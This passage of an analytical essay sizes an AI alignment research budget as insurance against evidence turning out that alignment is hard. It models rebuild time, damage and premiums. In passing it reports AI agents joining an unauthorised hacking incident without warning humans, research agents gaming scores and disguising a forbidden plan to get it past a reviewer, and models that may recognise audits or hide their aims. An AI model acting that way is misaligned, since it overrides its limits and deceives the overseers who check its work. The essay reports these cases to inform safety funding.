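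The other was the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. METR called it a "misalignment incident", and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites an agent that noted the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its peers were doing it. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an anonymous website, counts 1,206 agents with some involvement and about 700 whose records show them taking part. It adds that METR found no sign that any of them had tried to warn a human. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), thought METR's findings matched what people worried about alignment had long predicted.

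Whether this amounted to a reversal depends on where the funder started. Moving from a 10% credence that alignment is hard to 50% means going from odds of 1 to 9 to even odds, which takes evidence nine times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy. The incident was probably weaker evidence than that. Agents trained to complete tasks at almost any cost might do the same even if better training would fix the problem, and these agents recorded what they were doing in terms that people could read afterwards. A credence of 10% rises to 18% if the incident was twice as likely in the hard case, and to 25% if it was three times as likely. Those ratios are guesses, but a funder whose credence did not move at all should be able to explain why. A funder whose 10% already takes the incident into account should not count it again.

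### How far the experts disagree

Leike said in January 2026 that he was "the most optimistic I've been about alignment". He thinks people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He argues that they can check this model because its work is in their own field, but concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on supervising tasks where good work is hard to recognise. A reader replied that research done by many copies of related models would lack the independent errors that let scientists correct one another. This is a serious problem for the plan, because a human checker is most likely to miss subtle mistakes that all the copies share.

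Hubinger is less hopeful, and one reply to his post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that he undervalues the existing evidence. Older pessimistic theories predicted that intelligent machines would be ruthless optimisers, but the models that companies built behave more like people. A failed prediction should count against the theory behind it, though less so if the theory was about systems more capable than any that exist.

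*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* takes the most sceptical position, citing a proof that no finite set of observations can generally certify that a system is aligned across unlimited situations. The proof concerns the worst case, so it gives no probability that a particular system will fail. But it is a reason why a funder's estimate of the chance of reversal should never reach zero on test results alone.

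Some of the disagreement is about effort. Transformer reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on METR's investigation, believes the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. He describes the risk as "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, a funder that cuts the budget cannot treat its 10% estimate as fixed, because it may depend on the research continuing.

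Surveys are only a rough guide. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey took place in 2023, before nearly all the evidence above appeared. Like Dalrymple's figure, it concerns extinction rather than the chance that the good evidence reverses.

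A funder whose advisers disagree should use the average of their credences rather than the median. Suppose three equally credible advisers say 2%, 10% and 30%. The average is 14%, so the chance that the funder's credence ever reaches 50% can be as high as 28%. Using the median of 10% would cap that chance at 20%. The limit is proportional to the starting credence, so the most worried adviser's estimate can raise it substantially even when the other two advisers give much lower figures.

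### Errors in setting the number

Treating related results as independent can make the estimated chance of a reversal far too low. Suppose a model passes five audits, and each pass is twice as likely if alignment is easy as if it is hard. If the audits are independent, the combined evidence favours easy alignment by a factor of 32, and a 10% credence that alignment is hard falls to about 0.3%. If all five share a weakness, such as the model being able to recognise audits, they may together be little stronger evidence than a single pass, and the credence falls only to about 5%. The highest possible chance of a reversal is then roughly 10% instead of 0.7%. Automated audits are especially likely to share weaknesses, because the same few AI systems often write the scenarios, run them and score the answers.

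Bad results can be correlated too. The 700 or so agents in the Hugging Face incident came from one company and read one another's messages, so they are closer to a single observation than to 700. AISI's nine bad runs out of 43 were also repeats of one task with one model.

The other common error is to treat a funder's confidence as a frequency. An insurer can set a premium from thousands of past fires, but the 100 imagined futures only help with the arithmetic and aren't observed outcomes. The p/c limit doesn't fix this, because it checks whether a funder's beliefs agree with each other, not whether the 10% was sensible. A funder who says 10% when the evidence supports 20% will get a limit of 20% when it should be 40%. Past forecasts on questions that have since been settled, such as how the next model would score on a published audit, give some idea of how far to trust the starting figure.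 A funder who could defend anything from 5% to 20% should carry yearly rates of 1.5% and 7% through the rest of the calculation alongside the 3%.

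## Estimating rebuild time and the damage from being unprepared

How deeply an alignment funder could cut depends on the 3% yearly chance of a reversal, how quickly it could rebuild what it cut, and how much damage each unprepared year would do. Like the town council, it could make deep cuts if it could reverse them in time.

### How long a reduced field takes to regrow

Suppose the funder keeps a share k of today's capacity, and the field starts growing again at a steady rate g once the reversal arrives. After t years its strength is k × e^(gt), counting today's strength as 1. It has recovered when k × e^(gt) = 1, which gives

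rebuild lag = ln(1/k) / g.

A field that doubles every year has g = ln 2, or about 0.69. A funder who kept half the field would need one year to restore it. Restoring it from a quarter would take two years, and from a sixteenth, four. Each further halving adds a year but saves half as much money as the one before. On the sizing example's $500m budget, the first halving saves $250m a year, while going from an eighth to a sixteenth saves about $31m.

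A funder will be unprepared for longer if the emergency needs a larger field than today's. With two years' warning, a funder who kept a quarter of the field would be ready just in time if today's strength were enough. If the emergency needed four times today's strength, that funder would take four years to get ready and be unprepared for the last two. A funder who had cut nothing would take two years and be ready in time.

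There is little evidence on growth rates. The number of people working in technical AI safety took three years to double, from 2022 to 2025. Funding has grown much faster. Manifund's totals for the main funders, which also include work outside alignment, more than triple between 2025 and 2026.

| Growth after the reversal | Lag if half kept | Lag if a quarter kept | Lag if a sixteenth kept |
|---|---|---|---|
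| At the pace of headcount, 2022–2025 | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| Doubling every year | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| At the pace of funding, 2025–2026 | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |

The headcount grew without an emergency to speed it up. A reversal would bring in money and volunteers, and former alignment researchers could return faster than newcomers could learn the work. But funding can triple in a year without the research tripling, because somebody has to choose the grants and supervise the new staff. Even Resolution, with its $160m grant, plans to have no more than 80 staff within two years.

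The sizing example assumes the field doubles every year, three times as fast as its headcount has grown. That is optimistic unless AI systems do much of the work. A funder who doubts AI will contribute that much should use the first row, where keeping a quarter of the field leaves a six-year lag.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every researcher equally, but much of what experienced researchers know is never published. They may know which results failed to replicate, or how a model tends to behave when it is gaming a test. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a young field with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback. He raises this as an obstacle to training AIs to do the research, but it also makes humans slow to train. If the people who leave would have taught the next group, the cut lowers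 g as well as k. With a quarter of the field left, increasing the doubling time from 12 months to 18 increases the lag from two years to three.

The formula also fails when k is very small. It implies that a field cut from 600 researchers to one would recover in a little over nine years if it doubled every year. But a lone researcher cannot run large experiments, maintain shared tools or get anyone to review the results, and will probably leave. At k = 0 the formula gives an infinite lag, which is also wrong, since the field once grew from almost nobody. The minimum viable size is a matter of judgement, and it is probably smaller for theory, which needs few people, than for large experiments. A funder making a deep cut would do better to keep a few complete teams than a few people from every team.

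If grantmaking and hiring take d years before growth begins, the lag becomes d + ln(1/k)/g. With an invented delay of six months, a funder that keeps half the field faces a lag of 18 months instead of 12. This delay may be the cheapest part of the lag to shorten. The funder can arrange emergency grants in advance, keep a list of former researchers who would return, and reserve computing power.

The formula overstates the damage from the lag because it counts a field as unprepared until it is back to full strength, when a half-strength field is presumably of some use. If the harm a field prevents is proportional to its strength, two years of regrowing from a quarter of full strength do about as much damage as 11 months with no field at all. The worked examples still use the simpler count, and the overstatement partly offsets the omissions above and the loss of value in old results as models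 change.

### AI systems as fast capacity

If AI systems can do alignment research, a funder could rebuild partly by renting computers instead of hiring people. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tests this on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who must supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it performs as well as it can. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97, which cost about $18,000.

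In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five agents a wider set of ten known failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For seven of the ten, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one. The agents surpassed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

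The price matters more to a funder than who won. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. At $4 an hour, 600 agents, one for each full-time person in the field, could work day and night for a year for about $21m, plus the cost of the chips for their experiments, so the cost of research labour would hardly limit the rebuilding.

In a trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training. This is the best evidence so far that AI systems could restore a lost capability in days, at least for failures that people already know how to measure.

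Results from small models don't always carry over to larger ones. When Anthropic tried the agents' best weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. The agents also build on research people have published, so later agents would have less to work with if a funder let the human field lapse. In a single trial on sycophancy by Chen and colleagues, removing the initial review of earlier research cut the improvement from 29% of the possible gain to 21%.

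### Why human judgement may remain the limit

Both experiments gave the agents a score to raise. A reversal might instead reveal a failure that nobody has a test for, and then someone would have to design the test before the agents could start. Researchers at Anthropic conclude in their technical write-up that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations.

People also have to catch cheating. In the weak-to-strong experiment, one agent found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore its teacher. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. Most cases involved resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, and a few involved disguising a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewer. Another AI system did most of the checking in that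 study, and it may have missed some cases.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), published in October, reports that current research agents cannot locate such hacks well enough and that people still play a pivotal role in coming up with ideas. People may contribute most where no agreed measure of success exists yet, which could explain why giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference in the August study. Those agents already had benchmarks, whereas the October study was about creating them.

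Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, make the strongest case that this limit will last. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear standard of success, and are most worried about fuzzy tasks that people judge badly, such as deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a new model is safe. Ten AI-written studies might share a weakness, as related audits can, because they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave.

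Training can make such errors harder to find. If developers reward agents for work that human reviewers approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Researchers in most sciences eventually correct their errors through further experiments or practical failures. In alignment, the practical failure might be the release of a dangerous system, so the correction could come too late.

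Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He also thinks AI systems could use that research to develop better ways of checking the conceptual work. If he is right, less of the work will depend on human judgement over time, but the funder will still need enough experienced people at the start to evaluate the experiments.

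A simple adjustment to the lag shows how much this matters. Let h be the share of the rebuilding time that depends on human judgement, and let AI systems speed up the rest by a factor a. Then

adjusted lag = rebuild lag × (h + (1 − h)/a).

Suppose a funder kept a quarter of the field and faces a two-year lag. The values of h and a in this example are invented. If half the time depends on human judgement (h = 0.5) and AI makes the rest ten times as fast (a = 10), the lag falls to 1.1 years. Making the rest a hundred times as fast saves only about another month. Reducing the human share from a half to a tenth, still with a tenfold speed-up, cuts the lag to under five months. So a funder who expects plenty of AI labour should mainly keep the people who design evaluations and judge results, since agents can more easily replace those who run experiments.

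The reversal could also make the AI agents doing the research untrustworthy. If standard training turns out to produce models that hide their aims, the agents available for the emergency will probably have had the same training. Bowkis and colleagues find the plan risky even when they set aside deliberate sabotage. A funder could fall back on older, weaker models that it trusts more, but they would work more slowly. The lag is therefore worth calculating both with and without help from AI.

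### Damage as a product

Each year of unprepared time has a cost, which the funder can estimate by multiplying three numbers:

damage per unprepared year = added risk × value at stake × share of the harm a prepared field would prevent.

The added risk is the extra chance of catastrophe from spending a year with powerful AI systems whose alignment has come into doubt. If half of all reversals are false alarms, as in the earlier example of 100 futures, an average added risk of 0.1 percentage points means 0.2 points after a real reversal and none after a false one. The value at stake is what the catastrophe would destroy. The last factor is needed because even a full-strength field would fail to prevent most of the harm, and this funder supports only part of the field. It should count only harm that the funder's own research would prevent, since the $500m budget already leaves out work that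 others would pay for.

### Jones's estimate of what safety is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) offers a way to put a price on the first two factors, starting from Covid-19. The disease carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP trying to avoid it. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a comparable sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones treats this only as a suggestive benchmark, because there is little reason to think the response to Covid-19 cost the right amount.

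Jones's main argument uses the value of a statistical life, which American government agencies put at about $10m when they set safety rules. This is a price for small reductions in risk, not for a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10m to prevent one expected death. By the same arithmetic, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000), but the money would protect all of a person's remaining years, so he suggests that spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate if the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years.

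It's a stretch to apply a price for tiny risks to one as large as 1%, because people run short of money as the bill grows. Jones's formal model allows for this by making each further dollar of lost consumption hurt more than the last. A representative person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar costs as much in enjoyment today as it gains in expected future life. Jones rearranges that condition into

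s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here s is the share of income to spend on safety, and δ is the risk. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10m is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and an elasticity of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so the best level of spending is about 1.8% of GDP.

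The elasticity changes with the amount spent, so the full model describes effectiveness with two other numbers. The first, φ, is the share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove, and the second, ξ, is the share of that removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's baseline sets both at one half, with a 1% risk and a ten-year period. The best spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%.

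Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from 0–2%, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5m to $15m, and the period from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%, so in this model the best level is nearly always either large or zero. It is zero when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it.

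Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310bn a year. That is about 170 times what the main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. Jones told Gilson that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Jones's model covers everything that might reduce the danger from AI, including the danger that people misuse it to make biological weapons, so the 1% is not a target for alignment research alone.

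### From Jones's figures to $20bn a year

The sizing example takes the $10m from Jones and supplies its own invented figures for the other inputs. Suppose each unprepared year adds 0.1 percentage points to every American's risk of death. For one person that is worth 0.1% of $10m, or $10,000. For 335 million Americans it comes to $3.35 trillion. If the research that the funder could have kept would prevent 0.6% of this harm, the damage averted is

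$3.35 trillion × 0.6% = $20.1bn,

or about $20bn per unprepared year.

An added risk of 0.1% means 335,000 expected American deaths, and preventing 0.6% of them would save about 2,000 lives. The estimate therefore assumes that a year of full readiness after a reversal would lower each American's chance of dying by six in a million. Nobody has shown that alignment research can achieve this reduction, though it sounds modest.

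The $10m figure suits a government deciding on behalf of people who would pay for their own safety. A foundation with a fixed budget has to ask what else the money could do. If it could prevent a death elsewhere for $1m, it should value the 2,000 lives at $2bn and use that lower figure from the start.

But leaving out the rest of the world lowers the estimate. At $10m for each of eight billion lives, the same calculation would give $480bn. Agencies in poorer countries use lower values for a statistical life, but even a much smaller average would put the worldwide damage well above $20bn.

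### Longer lives and future people

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a conclusion that seems to undercut spending on caution. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, is then better than never launching if

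(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any risk below about 97%.

Someone who accepts such odds still has good reason to pay for alignment research, because a capable field makes a short delay worthwhile. Bostrom also models the best time to launch, given how fast research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20% (an invented figure) and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. His formula then gives a best wait of about eight months, and the risk at launch is still almost 19%. If research halves the risk each year, the best wait is about two and a half years, and the risk at launch is about 3%. Average life expectancy rises from roughly 1,120 years to 1,270.

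Bostrom mostly favours short pauses once a deployable system exists. He expects a "safety windfall" then, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. The fastest progress might last only weeks or months. A field that needed two years to rebuild would miss it, so being ready at that moment is especially valuable. His analysis does, however, weigh against responding to a reversal with a decades-long halt, since most people alive now would die before it ended.

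Counting future generations raises the value at stake. Jones considers a modest case in which there are as many future people as people alive today, and each has twice as much life to lose as the average American now. This triples the value of avoiding extinction and raises his baseline spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The same tripling would raise the sizing example from $20bn to $60bn. Bostrom notes that if all possible future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. With trillions of future lives in the calculation, almost any probability of a reversal would justify keeping the whole field, and the other inputs would hardly affect the result. The sizing example leaves future people out so that its result doesn't depend on settling how to count them.

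### The weakest input

The 0.6%, the share of catastrophic harm that alignment research would prevent, has less evidence behind it than any other figure in the product, and a funder has almost nothing to base it on. Agencies routinely use the $10m value for a life, and Jones's highest value is only three times his lowest. The added risk is a guess, but surveys and forecasts at least provide related estimates.

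Jones faced the same problem. He assumed values for φ and ξ because he could not estimate them from data, and his simulations drew them from nearly the whole possible range. His results depend heavily on both. If either is one-fifth of its baseline value, the best level of spending can fall from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

The 2026 experiments measure how far a method reduces a known failure in tests, but a model that flatters users less often is not necessarily less likely to cause a disaster. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how models behave in use. They did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

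Splitting the 0.6% into parts makes it easier to question. Suppose that during the year a prepared field has a 10% chance of finding a remedy that a depleted field would miss, developers have a 30% chance of adopting it in time, and the remedy then prevents 20% of the harm. The product is 0.6%. All three numbers are invented, and changes to them compound. Doubling each one raises the estimated damage from being unprepared to about $160bn a year, while halving each one lowers it to about $2.5bn. The chance of adoption is the easiest to check, because a funder can look up which earlier alignment findings developers used and how long they took to adopt them.

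## Calculating the level to keep as an insurance premium

If a funder estimates the yearly chance of a reversal at 3% and the damage at $20bn per unprepared year, it can calculate how much standing capacity is worth paying for. The method comes from insurance, with some changes because nobody would pay out after an AI catastrophe.

### Fair premiums and loading

A premium is actuarially fair if it equals the probability of the loss times its size. For example, if a household has $500,000 in assets, including a $400,000 house with a one-in-400 chance of burning down each year, the fair annual premium for the house is $1,000. Insurers also have to pay for staff and offices, so they could not stay in business at that price. They add a margin that economists call the *loading*.

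The household will accept some loading if it is risk-averse, meaning that each lost dollar hurts more when fewer are left. If it values every doubling of its wealth equally, it would pay up to about $2,000 for full cover, twice the fair price. But if it can choose how much cover to buy, it should buy less than full cover. Loubergé and Dionne (2024), in *Developments in Risk and Insurance Economics*, credit Kenneth Arrow and Jan Mossin with showing this in the 1960s for buyers who face a proportional loading. In Arrow's version, the policy covers everything above a deductible, because small losses hurt too little to justify the insurer's margin.

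When one house in 400 burns down, the insurer pays that household out of the other 399 households' premiums. This works for risks that strike people separately. Loubergé and Dionne, following Karl Borch, explain that people can share a risk to the whole economy but cannot diversify it away. A catastrophe caused by misaligned AI would hit policyholders and insurers together. Ihori and McGuire (2008) point out in *National Adversity* that even countries usually cannot buy market insurance.

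Money might also be of little use after an alignment failure. Cook and Graham studied insurance for irreplaceable things and found that a rational person typically doesn't insure them fully, because a payout can't buy them back. An alignment funder's premium therefore has to go toward reducing the loss itself, much as governments pay to keep vaccine factories on standby.

It is less clear whether the funder should accept a loading of its own, paying more than a dollar to avert a dollar of expected loss. That might be reasonable because the loss would fall on everyone at once. But the $20bn is based on what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death, so a large loading for fear of dying would count some of that fear twice. The sizing example starts with no loading.

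### Self-insurance and self-protection

The terms self-insurance and self-protection come from a 1972 article by the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker. Sprinklers in a house are self-insurance against fire, and safer wiring is self-protection. One of the article's results, as Loubergé and Dionne summarise it, is that a risk-averse person with no access to market insurance will do some of both, but will generally stop before eliminating the risk, because the last reductions cost more than they are worth.

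Alignment research can be self-insurance or self-protection, depending on which event counts as the loss. If the loss is the reversal, when people learn that alignment is hard, a reserve of researchers is self-insurance, because it cannot change whether alignment is hard but can reduce the damage that follows the discovery. The same researchers provide self-protection if the loss is the catastrophe itself, because they make it less likely. The sizing example treats the reversal as the loss, as does the table for the four kinds of research that its funder supports.

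| Kind of research | Self-protection: makes a reversal less likely | Self-insurance: reduces the damage after one |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and robustness | Improves the training that might otherwise fail | Little, if the method itself is what failed |
| Interpretability and evaluations | Little; good detection may bring the reversal forward | Tools and staff to diagnose the fault |
| Control and misaligned test models | Little | Limits on what a faulty model can do, and models on which to test remedies |
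| Theory and safety by design | May produce training methods that keep working | An alternative if the usual methods fail |

A funder choosing what to keep for an emergency should therefore give less weight to the first row, which companies would mostly pay for anyway. Keeping a research reserve is both "prevention" and "precaution" as Courbage, Peter and colleagues use the terms in *Prevention and Precaution*. Prevention covers self-insurance and self-protection, and precaution is action taken while information is limited but may improve.

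Ihori and McGuire show why one person should set the budgets for both. They imagine an island that floods every other year without dikes, every six years with low dikes and every 11 years with high ones. The island also stockpiles food for the flood years. To have 100 pounds ready, it must put aside 100 pounds in each dry year without dikes, 20 pounds with low dikes and 10 with high ones. An agency that builds dikes without counting this reduction will build too few, and in one version of the model it builds none. Ihori and McGuire call this mistake self-inflicted moral hazard.

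Alignment funders could make the same mistake if one team paid for better training methods and another for emergency capacity. In the sizing example, suppose better training cut the true yearly chance of a reversal from 3% to 2%. If the reserve stayed the same, the expected loss would fall by about $26m a year. The funder could also shrink the reserve, which would bring the total saving to about $35m. A team that looked only at losses would miss the extra $9m.

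### Deriving the sizing rule

Let B be the yearly alignment budget and k the share of it that the funder keeps. From here on, h is the yearly chance of a reversal (it stood earlier for the human share of rebuilding time), and D is the damage per unprepared year. The cost to minimise is

yearly cost = Bk + hD × expected unprepared time.

The first term is the premium and the second is the remaining expected loss. Keeping more of the field funded raises the premium and lowers the expected loss.

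A field that grows at rate g needs ln(1/k)/g years to regain today's strength. The example uses an exponential distribution with mean 1/g for the uncertain warning time, so the chance that the warning lasts more than t years is e^(−gt). For a field that doubles every year, the mean is about 17 months. Half of all reversals come with more than one year's warning, a quarter with more than two, and an eighth with more than three.

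This distribution suits a funder with no idea when the dangerous systems will arrive, because under it, how long a warning has already lasted doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. Setting the mean to exactly 1/g is only a convenience that keeps the algebra short. With that mean, the chance that the warning outlasts the rebuilding is e^(−g × lag), which equals k, so a funder that keeps a quarter of the field has a 25% chance of being ready in time.

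At any moment t before the rebuilding ends, the field is unprepared if the warning has already run out, which has probability 1 − e^(−gt). Adding up these probabilities from the reversal to the end of the rebuilding gives

expected unprepared time = (ln(1/k) − 1 + k)/g.

To find the best share, consider keeping slightly more. Each extra unit of k costs B and shortens the rebuilding by 1/(gk) years. That helps only if the warning would have run out first, which happens with probability 1 − k. The funder should stop where the cost of a little more capacity equals the loss it averts:

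B = hD × (1 − k)/(gk), and so k = hD/(hD + gB).

In the sizing example, B is $500m, h is 3%, D is $20bn and g is 0.69. Then hD is $600m and gB is about $347m, so the best share is 600/947, or 63%. The funder keeps about $317m of its $500m.

| Share kept | Premium | Expected unprepared time after a reversal | Expected yearly loss | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $500m | None | $0 | $500m |
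| Three quarters | $375m | 0.7 months | $33m | $408m |
| 63% | $317m | 1.6 months | $78m | $395m |
| Half | $250m | 3.3 months | $167m | $417m |
| A quarter | $125m | 11 months | $551m | $676m |
| A sixteenth | $31m | 32 months | $1,588m | $1,620m |

The total cost changes little between keeping a half and keeping three quarters, so the funder doesn't need to find 63% exactly. For large mistakes, keeping too little costs more than keeping too much. Keeping everything costs $105m a year more than the best choice, while cutting to a quarter, which misses by about as much in the other direction, costs $281m more. Cutting to a sixteenth costs over $1.2bn more.

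The table also shows why Ihori and McGuire call a "fair" price ambiguous for self-insurance. An insurance company sells every unit of cover at one price, but each additional dollar spent on self-insurance averts less expected loss than the one before. Expanding from a quarter of the field to 63% averts about $2.50 of expected loss per dollar spent, while expanding from 63% to the whole field averts 42 cents per dollar. A programme officer could defend the full $500m by quoting its excellent average return, even though the last $183m averts less expected loss than it costs.

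### What changes the answer

The next table changes one input at a time, so the mean warning stays at 17 months except in the two rows that alter it. If w is the mean warning in years, the best share for any growth and warning satisfies (1 − k^(1/(gw)))/k = gB/(hD). This reduces to the simpler rule when w = 1/g.

| Change | Share kept | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | $317m |
| Damage of $2bn per unprepared year | 15% | $74m |
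| Damage of $200bn | 95% | $473m |
| Yearly chance of reversal of 1% | 37% | $183m |
| Yearly chance of 1.5% | 46% | $232m |
| Yearly chance of 7% | 80% | $401m |
| Yearly chance of 10% | 85% | $426m |
| Field doubles every six months | 35% | $176m |
| Field doubles every three years | 94% | $468m |
| Mean warning twice as long | 50% | $252m |
| No warning at all | 100% | $500m |
| Funder accepts a 50% loading | 72% | $361m |

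How fast headcount can grow after a reversal matters about as much as how likely the reversal is. If headcount doubles every three years, as it has in the past, the funder should cut hardly anything. Doubling every six months is close to the case where AI systems speed up half of the rebuilding work tenfold. In this example, the funder's view of how much AI agents could help in an emergency therefore changes the level of funding to keep by almost $300m a year.

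The chance of reversal and the damage enter the rule only as a product, so halving one and doubling the other doesn't change the answer. A funder who is unsure of both should use the average of the product. Suppose the funder thinks $2bn, $20bn and $200bn are equally likely values for the damage. The middle value gives a funding level of $317m, but the average is $74bn, which gives $432m. Most of that increase comes from the largest guess, so there is good reason to examine the basis for it.

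### When the stakes are in the trillions

The $20bn is only 0.6% of the $3.35 trillion that Americans stand to lose from a year of added risk. If the research could prevent all of that harm, the funder would keep 99.7% of the budget under the rule. With this much at stake, modest changes in the probability of a reversal or the price of a life hardly affect the decision, which depends almost entirely on how much of the harm the research can prevent. The funder keeps 95% of the budget if the research prevents 6% of the harm, half if it prevents about 0.35%, and 15% if it prevents 0.06%.

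Counting the rest of the world lowers that threshold, but the dispute is still about how effective the research is, not how bad extinction would be. If eight billion people each valued avoiding the same added risk at $10,000, the stakes would be $80 trillion, and half the field would be worth keeping at an effectiveness of just 0.014%. Anyone who wanted to close the programme would then have to argue that the research is nearly useless, because even a small benefit would justify keeping it.

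Jones finds something similar for a whole economy. In his model, the best spending is zero only if the product of two numbers is below 1. The first is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, multiplied by the number of years available. The second is what people would pay to escape that risk, in years of GDP. His baseline values are 5 and 0.6, so the product is 3. Larger stakes raise the second number, so less effective research can still justify some spending, but research with no effect can't, however large the stakes.

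Unlike Jones's model, the sizing rule never recommends closing the programme, because under its formula a field cut to nothing would never regrow. This can mislead. If the field could instead be restarted from scratch in six years, and damage were below roughly $500m per unprepared year, closing would be cheaper than keeping the 4% or less that the rule recommends. A reserve that small might be too small to keep functioning anyway, so a funder whose answer is a few percent should compare it with closure.

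### Assumptions that matter

The rule assumes that today's budget would be adequate in an emergency. If a reversal required a field twice today's size, the rule would set the budget at $464m. If it required a field four times today's size, the best budget would be $604m. That is more than the field receives now, so the funder should increase spending rather than treat the current level as a ceiling.

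It also treats rebuilding as free, although emergency hiring would cost money. If restoring the whole field from nothing cost an extra $1bn, and smaller cuts cost proportionally less to reverse, the funder should keep $324m instead of $317m. The difference is small because the funder would pay the extra cost only if there were a reversal. At a 3% yearly chance of reversal, the expected cost of that $1bn is $30m a year.

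The third assumption, that research does no good until a reversal, is too pessimistic because researchers also find and fix faults in current models. If every dollar spent also produced 20 cents of such benefits, the funder should keep $342m.

By contrast, counting the harm that a half-rebuilt field would prevent lowers the best share. If it prevented half as much harm as a full-strength field, the best share would drop to about 40%, or $200m. The reduction is largest for control research, where a small team can install safeguards quickly, and smallest for work that yields nothing until someone finds a solution.

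### Moral hazard

Loubergé and Dionne report Ehrlich and Becker's finding that people who buy more market insurance spend less on limiting their own losses. Bourgeon and Picard (2026), in *Self-insurance and market insurance substitutability*, reach a sharply different conclusion for some cases with a high loading, and note that the original result assumed an accident with a single fixed cost. The worry is that alignment research will have a similar effect, and AI companies will release riskier systems because research has made AI safer or because they expect researchers to be on hand if something goes wrong.

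Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe one way alignment research can increase risk, which they call a "dangerous valley". A company won't release a system so badly aligned that it would probably ruin the company too. A very well aligned system is mostly safe to release. In between, the risk may be low enough for the company, which collects the profits, but too high for society, which bears most of the harm. Research that improves a badly aligned system only enough to reach this middle range makes a disaster more likely, because the company may then release it.

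Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, models this argument mathematically. A company takes the amount of safety work S as given and chooses a level of capability C. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), which rises with safety work and falls with capability. If everyone survives, the company gets C + w, where w is the value it places on life without the system. The company maximizes its expected payoff, e^(−C/S)(C + w), by choosing C = S − w, or zero if S is less than w. When S is at least w, the chance of survival is therefore e^(−(1 − w/S)).

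If the company thinks life without AI is no better than extinction (w = 0), survival stays at 37% however much safety work others do, because the company converts all of it into capability. If it values life without AI, as most people would, more safety work makes survival *less* likely. The result holds only if there is no limit to how much the company can gain from capability. The table uses invented values, with w set to 1 and a ceiling of 3 added in the last column.

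| Safety work | Capability chosen, no ceiling | Survival, no ceiling | Survival, capability capped at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
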